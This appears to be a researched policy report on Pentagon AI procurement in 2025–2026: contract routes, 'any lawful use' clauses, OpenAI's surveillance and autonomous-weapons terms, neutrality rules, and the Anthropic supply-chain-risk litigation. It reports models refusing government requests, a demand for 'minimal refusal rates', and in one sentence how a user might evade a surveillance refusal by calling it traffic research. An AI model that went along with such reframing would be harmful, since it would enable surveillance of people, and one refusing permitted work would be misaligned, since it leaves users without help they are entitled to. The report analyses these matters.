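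The most direct route is a prototype agreement between the Pentagon and the developer. The department has used "other transactions" for this, a flexible type of agreement that Hegseth made a default for software in March 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that these agreements do not automatically include the protections of ordinary federal contracts, such as clauses that let officials examine a company's costs. Contracting officials have to decide which protections to include.

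The military can also get a model through another company's product. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) told combatant commands that they could use commercial models through Ask Sage, a platform that powers an Army workspace, and that other staff could use models embedded in Advana and Palantir's Maven Smart System. In such cases, the developer may have no direct agreement with the Pentagon. It sells access to a cloud company or to Palantir, which sells the finished service to the military, and the developer must rely on that company to pass on any restrictions. The buyer also learns less about the model when it buys through an intermediary. White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) warned federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* that what they can find out or change in these purchases depends on the developer's willingness to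 help.

A company whose chatbot is already on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, needs further approval to run it on the separate networks for classified work. The Pentagon sorts its networks by "Impact Level." Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### The 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A company may receive much less, and the CDAO did not say how much of the combined $800 million maximum it had committed or expected to spend.

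The length of OpenAI's award is uncertain. *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says the company won a one-year contract in June 2025, while *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) says the contract lasts two years.

Much of what is known about the work comes from more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that a news outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that, in addition to supplying software, all four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on models they expected to build, and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and test data for military tasks. Google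 was also to lead seminars on responsible AI.

The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting. The cuts to DOT&E's independent testers strengthen her objection. But developers see their unreleased models before anyone else does, so the Pentagon should still ask them for forecasts.

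The Pentagon later added more work to the agreements, but it blacked out the descriptions before releasing them.

### Who holds classified-network agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them:

- SpaceX, which now includes xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
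- NVIDIA
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The department may have added more companies since. Some of the eight mainly supply chips or computing services, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by the time of the announcement, so a company with an agreement may not yet have a model in use on a secret network. The companies promised to "provide resources" for deployment, but the Pentagon gave no dates.

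Anthropic was excluded from defense work because it refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected in September to finish moving classified work off the company's models by October.

### Where a limit can sit

A developer that wants to prohibit a use of its model, such as mass surveillance, can write the restriction into its usage policy or the contract, or build it into the technology.

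A *usage policy* is the easiest restriction for a company to write or abandon, because the company alone controls it. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge against AI for surveillance and weapons. A usage policy also binds the Pentagon only if the agreement makes it binding, and the agreement can give other terms precedence.

Neither side can change a *contract clause* without the other's consent. If the customer breaks it, the company can end the agreement or go to court, but it first has to find out about the breach, which is difficult when the work is classified. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

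*Technical controls* operate without legal review. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The developer can keep updating these controls if it manages the servers the model runs on. The controls are fallible, however. A model trained for the public might refuse to estimate a bomb's blast radius for an officer who is trying to keep civilians outside it. Another user might get around a refusal to help with surveillance by describing the work as traffic research.

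The Pentagon has shown an interest in this last kind of limit. Biddle found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, which was among the documents the government released. Both sides signed a separate form on February 6, 2026, recording OpenAI's acceptance of an agreement with the same version number. OpenAI replied that the wording came from an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement did not include it. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to the language.

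A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. But the news outlet had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused requests, but it does not establish that OpenAI promised one.

### The "any lawful use" clause

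Hegseth tried to remove most company limits at once by ordering an "any lawful use" clause in his AI strategy memorandum. The deadline for adding it to the department's AI contracts was July 8, 2026. LexBlog, a site that collects lawyers' commentary, noted that the department had not released the wording. No standard text appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether officials met the deadline with one clause for every company or negotiated a separate version with each.

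The May agreements used a similar phrase, "lawful operational use." Two days before the deadline, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the terms. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether the companies had received the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic.

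The General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian agency that runs purchasing programs for the whole government, had drafted a clause requiring AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes." It dropped that requirement by August, according to EPIC (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final version took effect on October 19 and overrides any conflicting terms of service. But the final clause mainly protects government data, and without the deleted requirement, a vendor's rule against surveillance would not obviously conflict with it.

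Limiting military use of AI to "lawful" purposes excludes a great deal. An order to kill prisoners, for example, is illegal whatever software the military uses. But the limit excludes much less where lawmakers have not acted, and the Pentagon and the developers have argued most over two such areas.

The Constitution and several statutes restrict government surveillance of Americans, but they mostly address information that the government collects or demands, and much of the same information is for sale. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over long-term location records. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

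No statute forbids the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out. The main restriction on them is Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite. If he loosened it, a contract that permits any lawful use would permit more without being amended.

The word also leaves open who decides what is legal, the same gap that Vinh Nguyen found in NSPM-11. The Pentagon's lawyers usually make the first judgment, often in secret, and a court may never review it. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on Democrat Mark Warner's website criticizes Hegseth's AI strategy for "clear disregard" of mechanisms for legal oversight. This is a serious weakness because the policy makes legality the only limit.

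### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published part of the wording the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

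The contract is looser than the red lines. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes," consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If no rule requires human control of a particular drone, this clause does not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it.

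In the original surveillance passage, the Pentagon similarly agreed to follow existing law on private information and not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost any real program has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or an end date, so it might not count as "unconstrained."

After critics pointed out these gaps, Altman said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI announced stronger wording on March 2. Under this wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service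 without a new agreement.

The amendment closes the most obvious gap, but its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws," are ambiguous. They could mean that the law requires the ban, or that the ban covers only what the law already prohibits. On the narrower reading, the Pentagon could still use purchased data in any way that was already legal. The explicit mention of commercial data is evidence against that reading, since there would have been little reason to add it if the amendment changed nothing.

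At first, it was also unclear whether the amendment was binding. On March 3, SiliconANGLE cited an Axios report that the two sides had not formally signed it. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's restrictions were in "our signed agreement," but did not quote the March wording. The Intercept (2026) argued in March that OpenAI's changing explanations raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

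OpenAI says it also relies on safeguards outside the contract. The system runs only in the cloud, and the company controls its "safety stack," the classifiers and other technical safeguards around the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and its safety researchers stay involved. The February 27 contract document that The Intercept obtained supports part of this account. It provides for engineers who can work alongside combatant commands and includes a section on "System Oversight," which the government redacted in full.

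OpenAI argues that a cloud-only system cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It does not cover a model on a distant server that picks targets and sends them to drones over a working connection. In that case, OpenAI has to depend on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

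OpenAI also says its contract fixes today's laws and policies, so that a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published wording supports this only in part. The testing requirement cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. Other sections of the contract may settle the matter, but OpenAI did not publish them with this wording.

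OpenAI's control of the safety stack may eventually conflict with the ban on vendor interference in NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the deal. If an updated OpenAI classifier began blocking part of an operation, the Pentagon could call that interference, while OpenAI could say it was enforcing the contract.

### What is known about Google and xAI

xAI reached a deal for classified work in February 2026, and Google followed after the talks with Anthropic broke down. The Pentagon describes both companies' May agreements as allowing "lawful operational use." It has not said whether they contain anything like OpenAI's amendment. Warren asked how xAI's February terms differed from the May ones, which suggests that senators did not know either.

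The documents released in September reveal little about the terms Google and xAI agreed to. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents about the two companies, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, where such a section would be most likely to appear. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Google and xAI could have accepted those terms, negotiated tighter limits or asked for no limits.

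| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use," as the Pentagon describes it | "Lawful operational use," as the Pentagon describes it |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data | Classified-network wording not among the released papers | Classified-network wording not among the released papers |
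| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Classified-network wording not among the released papers | Classified-network wording not among the released papers |
| Technical controls | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared staff | No oversight section in the released prototype papers | No oversight section in the released prototype papers |

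### One request under each set of terms

Suppose a military command buys six months of phone location records covering two million Americans. The broker has replaced the owners' names with numbers. An officer asks a model to find every phone that spent time near three military bases and infer where its owner lives and works.

Under the Pentagon's wording for Google and xAI, the answer depends on whether the request is lawful. A department lawyer could reason that the command bought the data on the open market, demanded nothing from a phone company and had a legitimate interest in protecting its bases. If the lawyer approved the request, only an unpublished limit in the agreements or a refusal by the model could block it.

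Under OpenAI's February wording, the officer would probably also get permission. The officer could argue that the search is not "unconstrained," because it covers three places and a fixed period, and that information anyone can buy is not private.

The request should fail under OpenAI's March amendment because the officer is deliberately tracking people in the United States with commercially acquired data. Removing the names makes little difference, because a phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's address and therefore their identity.

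A request to find foreign agents would be harder to judge. If the model had to search the same two million records, the Pentagon could say that any surveillance of Americans was incidental, not intentional. Warren asked whether the agreements with all eight companies allowed this kind of incidental surveillance. If the officer asked only how many phones passed each gate per hour, the model could answer without tracking anyone.

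OpenAI would also have to notice the request. Its classifier might flag coordinates in Virginia and a question about home addresses, but a table of numbers would not show who had bought the data or what a lawyer had approved. An OpenAI employee with a security clearance could ask the command, though the public terms do not show whether it would have to answer.

### The rules on ideological neutrality

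While Hegseth was trying to remove developers' limits on military use of their models, the White House was adding requirements for the models' answers. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

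The exception for visible judgments makes this partly a disclosure rule. A company could instruct its model to favor one side of an argument and still comply, as long as the user could easily read the instruction.

On December 11, 2025, Vought told agencies how to apply the principles. His guidance covers the military departments but exempts national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems as far as practicable. The exemption covers a model that helps choose targets but not a chatbot that explains travel rules to soldiers. NSPM-11 later prohibited "ideological bias" in the exempt systems too.

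Vought did not set a test score that a model must reach. Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents, and every vendor must be asked for at least:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, its training, its known risks and its test results;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Buyers who want more assurance can ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. They can also ask for the results of bias tests that use paired prompts. A tester might request arguments for and against a tax increase and check whether the model writes both equally well. Vought told agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

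This approach costs little and spares officials from writing an approved answer to every political question, but it makes buyers depend heavily on what the vendor chooses to test and report. A model might pass every paired test about taxes and still give slanted answers about a war. Users can report such answers, and if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. A vendor that tries to fix the problem faces much less risk of termination, even if it succeeds only partly.

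Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on October 20, more than seven months later. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance mandatory and supplied three templates: a memorandum for choosing how much documentation a purchase needs, instructions for bidders, and contract language. Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of the purchase, so a company selling the same model to the Army and the Navy could face different demands.

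EPIC and three other advocacy groups called the principles "ill-defined" when GSA proposed adding them to its own contract terms. The criticism is fair for neutrality, because people who disagree about politics often disagree about which answers are neutral. Truthfulness on factual questions is easier to check, and military users have good reason to want it.

The guidance also fits awkwardly with Hegseth's AI strategy. Vought wants buyers to obtain a developer's acceptable use policy so that they know which uses the developer considers inappropriate, but Hegseth wants models free of any such policy that could limit lawful military use. A Pentagon buyer may have to obtain the policy and then negotiate to remove its restrictions.

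### Should the government or the vendor set the limits?

One argument for leaving limits on military AI to elected government is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress but have no say over a company's usage policy. Companies also change those policies when it suits them, as OpenAI and Google did. With several suppliers, the military could end up with several sets of rules. One headquarters' model might then help with a lawful order while another's refuses, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

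Khlaaf's criticism of risk forecasting supports part of this argument, although she was not defending the Pentagon. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI companies to take over life-or-death judgments. Her objection could also apply to a company that decides which military operations are acceptable.

Supporters of vendor limits can reply that the government consents to any limit in a contract it signs. A company that cannot accept the terms can decline to sell, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Developers also know their models' faults better than their customers do. A company that has seen its model confuse ambulances with missile launchers has a good reason to keep the model out of targeting, even if the law allows that use.

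The law may also lag behind what AI makes possible. A rule that allows the purchase of location records may have done limited harm when analysts could study a few hundred people, but it permits surveillance on a much larger scale when a model can process the records of two million. Warren argued that an "all lawful use" standard could allow "gross violations of domestic civil liberties" and harm to civilians.

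The argument that elected officials should set the limits on military AI is strongest where they have made a decision. Congress has not decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans, and it has not banned lethal autonomous weapons. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" therefore mostly leave the executive branch, which is also the customer, to set the limits in these areas.

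Vendor limits can fill some of that gap, but not reliably. They differ between companies, outsiders can rarely check them, and a company may drop them to win business. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's standard. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the close cooperation described in the contracts "casts some doubt" on the limits companies say they have placed on the military.

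Congress could settle both questions by statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. To do that well, lawmakers need to know what the current agreements allow. On November 20, 2026, Trump made it harder for them to get this information from the companies. According to Crowell & Moring, he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

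## The Anthropic dispute and the court rulings

In early 2026, the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a public break with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had used since 2024. In little more than a week, a disagreement over two contract terms escalated into a ban on the company's products across the federal government. Two federal courts later reviewed different parts of the ban and disagreed about why the government had acted.

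### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It also awarded the company a two-year prototype agreement in July 2025. Most military users accessed a version of Claude called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms.

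Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

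In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses." The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael. Amodei wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

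In a long January essay, Amodei also publicly called for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he returned to the subject in a newspaper interview on February 12. By then, news reports were describing the contract talks and quoting Hegseth's complaint about models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

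Those threats are hard to reconcile and make more sense as bargaining, because one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as too important to give up.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Navy contract from renting servers to Anthropic.

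Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the whole department to remove the company's products within 180 days.

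### Who decides in an emergency?

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The California ruling does not show that the Pentagon had planned either use, though such plans would probably be secret.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. If a warship came under attack from more armed boats than its crew could track, for example, the captain might want Claude to assign weapons to targets without a person approving each shot. The captain would have to decide within seconds whether this counted as "lethal autonomous warfare." Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception,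 but the captain in this example would not have time to call.

Michael also doubted that the software would follow instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of values, and nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive had also questioned a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which left officials wondering whether the company would object to its use in other operations.

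Anthropic could reply that if the Pentagon planned neither use, the limits would barely restrict it. A written limit would matter if the plans changed. Amodei argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do with Americans' data, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone.

Anthropic also responded to the incidents. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

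In the warship example, Anthropic could not have stopped the captain because it had no access to the deployed model. The captain would have risked breaching the contract, but any legal dispute would have come afterward. Claude might still have refused because of its training. The department tests each model before use, which should catch many refusals but probably not all.

The emergency is the Pentagon's best argument, and a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms or insist on a standing exception for self-defense. It is a much weaker reason for also stopping other contractors from using Claude in their military work.

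### Two laws and two courts

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures but chose a rarely used law instead. Hegseth actually relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code dates from 2010, when Congress feared that global supply chains would let enemies plant malicious code or counterfeit parts in American systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to agency heads across the government.

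| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
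| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice and a chance to respond, which may come later in an urgent case |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation ruled unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, September 25 |

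Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to do unrelated private business with a supplier.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately, and winning one case would not remove the restrictions at issue in the other. Under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days from notice to petition the appeals court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed that petition on March 9 and sued in San Francisco the same day over the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

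### The California rulings

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three actions while the case continued. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to change suppliers by lawful means.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order.

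Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's decision. The government then had to prove that it would have made the same decision if the company had stayed silent.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in Michael's risk memo, where he had written that the danger grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." In his post, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits for about two years without recording any security concern.

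The government replied that it would have seen the same risk in a company that refused its terms quietly. It noted that Amodei had promoted AI safety for years without penalty. Lin was not persuaded, partly because government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed that risk.

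The technical case for the designation changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company cannot access it. A new version must pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

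She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. Michael said reorganizations had given that job to his office. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress, though the law requires it. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on commercial dealings.

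At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### The Washington rulings

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it heard the case. The three judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that they still accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm." The judges sped up the case, but their order did not settle whether the exclusion was legal.

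Two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case at the May 19 hearing. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion on September 25.

Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over a military operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

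The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in 2025 despite its well-known views, and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It acted only when the company refused a term that officials considered essential.

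Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 act did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier also criticizes the majority, for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

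Much depends on the phrase "otherwise manipulate." In the act, it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," which suggests Congress meant hostile acts. On its own, "manipulate" could describe a developer that openly trains its product to refuse certain tasks. The narrower reading seems better, because the broader one would cover almost every AI company. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary," which supports the government's position.

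The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the courts could differ

Lin and the appeals court disagreed partly because they applied different laws. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary," and she thought the word could not describe a supplier that argued openly over contract terms. The appeals court did not have to apply that word.

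The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no military role and a boycott that the government could not defend. The appeals court considered only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, an area where judges traditionally defer more to the military.

The judges also focused on different technical facts, both accurate, that relate to different risks. Lin emphasized that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude after delivery, while the majority in Washington was more concerned about restrictions the company had trained into the model beforehand.

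The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic deserved a hearing before the government acted. Lin found no emergency that justified acting without one. The appeals court was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterward, which the 2018 act allows in urgent cases. The urgency is open to doubt because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its request to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

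The rulings conflict directly on retaliation. Both courts examined the same events, and the timing cannot show which was right, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticized it in the same public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas because it said in advance what would happen if Anthropic rejected the term, which suggests that even a quiet refusal would have brought some punishment. Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin.

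The government probably had both motives, so the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the public criticism, while under the test Katsas stated, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

The Washington ruling does not overturn Lin's, because appeals from California's federal courts go to a different court, the Ninth Circuit. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

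### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The exclusion under the 2018 act stayed in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude even after Lin's injunction. The 180 days ended at the start of September, and by early October the department had said it no longer used Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System.

It is unclear whether that statement covered the National Security Agency, which, according to news reports, had begun using Claude Mythos by April. White House officials were discussing further work with the company around the same time. Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The inference is reasonable, although an agency could trust a model to look for flaws in code and still not want it in a targeting system.

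Anthropic also lost its defense contracts, though the exact date is uncertain. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse places the cancellations soon after the March designation, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million, but the company feared losing far more elsewhere. It estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked about the risks of working with Anthropic. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense.

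The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. The estimate came from Anthropic, and no public data show how much business it has lost.

### Contractors and other developers

Contractors still have to work out which uses of Claude they may keep. For example, a firm might sell the Army a planning tool built on Claude, use Claude to write code for a different Army product, and use it to summarize job applications.

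Hegseth's February post would have banned all of these uses. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld clearly covers the planning tool. It should not cover the personnel office, which does no work for the Pentagon. The code is harder to classify. The finished product does not contain Claude, but the firm used Claude to help perform a military contract. Trade groups told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that included work done with Claude.

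A cautious contractor may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether. Lawyers at the law firm Blank Rome listed this among the steps contractors should consider, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Pentagon conceded that it had no power to order a boycott, but it could get part of one if contractors take this step.

The trade groups also feared that the government could treat their members the same way. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain its business. In California, 38 people who work on AI said the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Those fears are plausible but hard to measure, because companies rarely disclose a decision to keep quiet.

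### How much power does a vendor have left?

The two courts reached different results but agree on more than those results suggest. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so even her ruling would not help a company keep a contract if the department simply disliked the company's terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and no court has decided whether he could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions.

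A company that refuses loses its own sales to the Pentagon. The rulings mostly concern the further losses a designation causes, which include the company's place in other companies' military products and perhaps the business of nervous customers outside defense. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon impose a designation, at least on facts like these. In June, Trump added another penalty with NSPM-11's contract-termination rule.

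The ruling's reach is uncertain. The majority relied on the combination of restrictions trained into the model, earlier refusals and a dispute about a real operation. A developer whose contract included a limit but whose model had never refused a military request could argue that its case was different.

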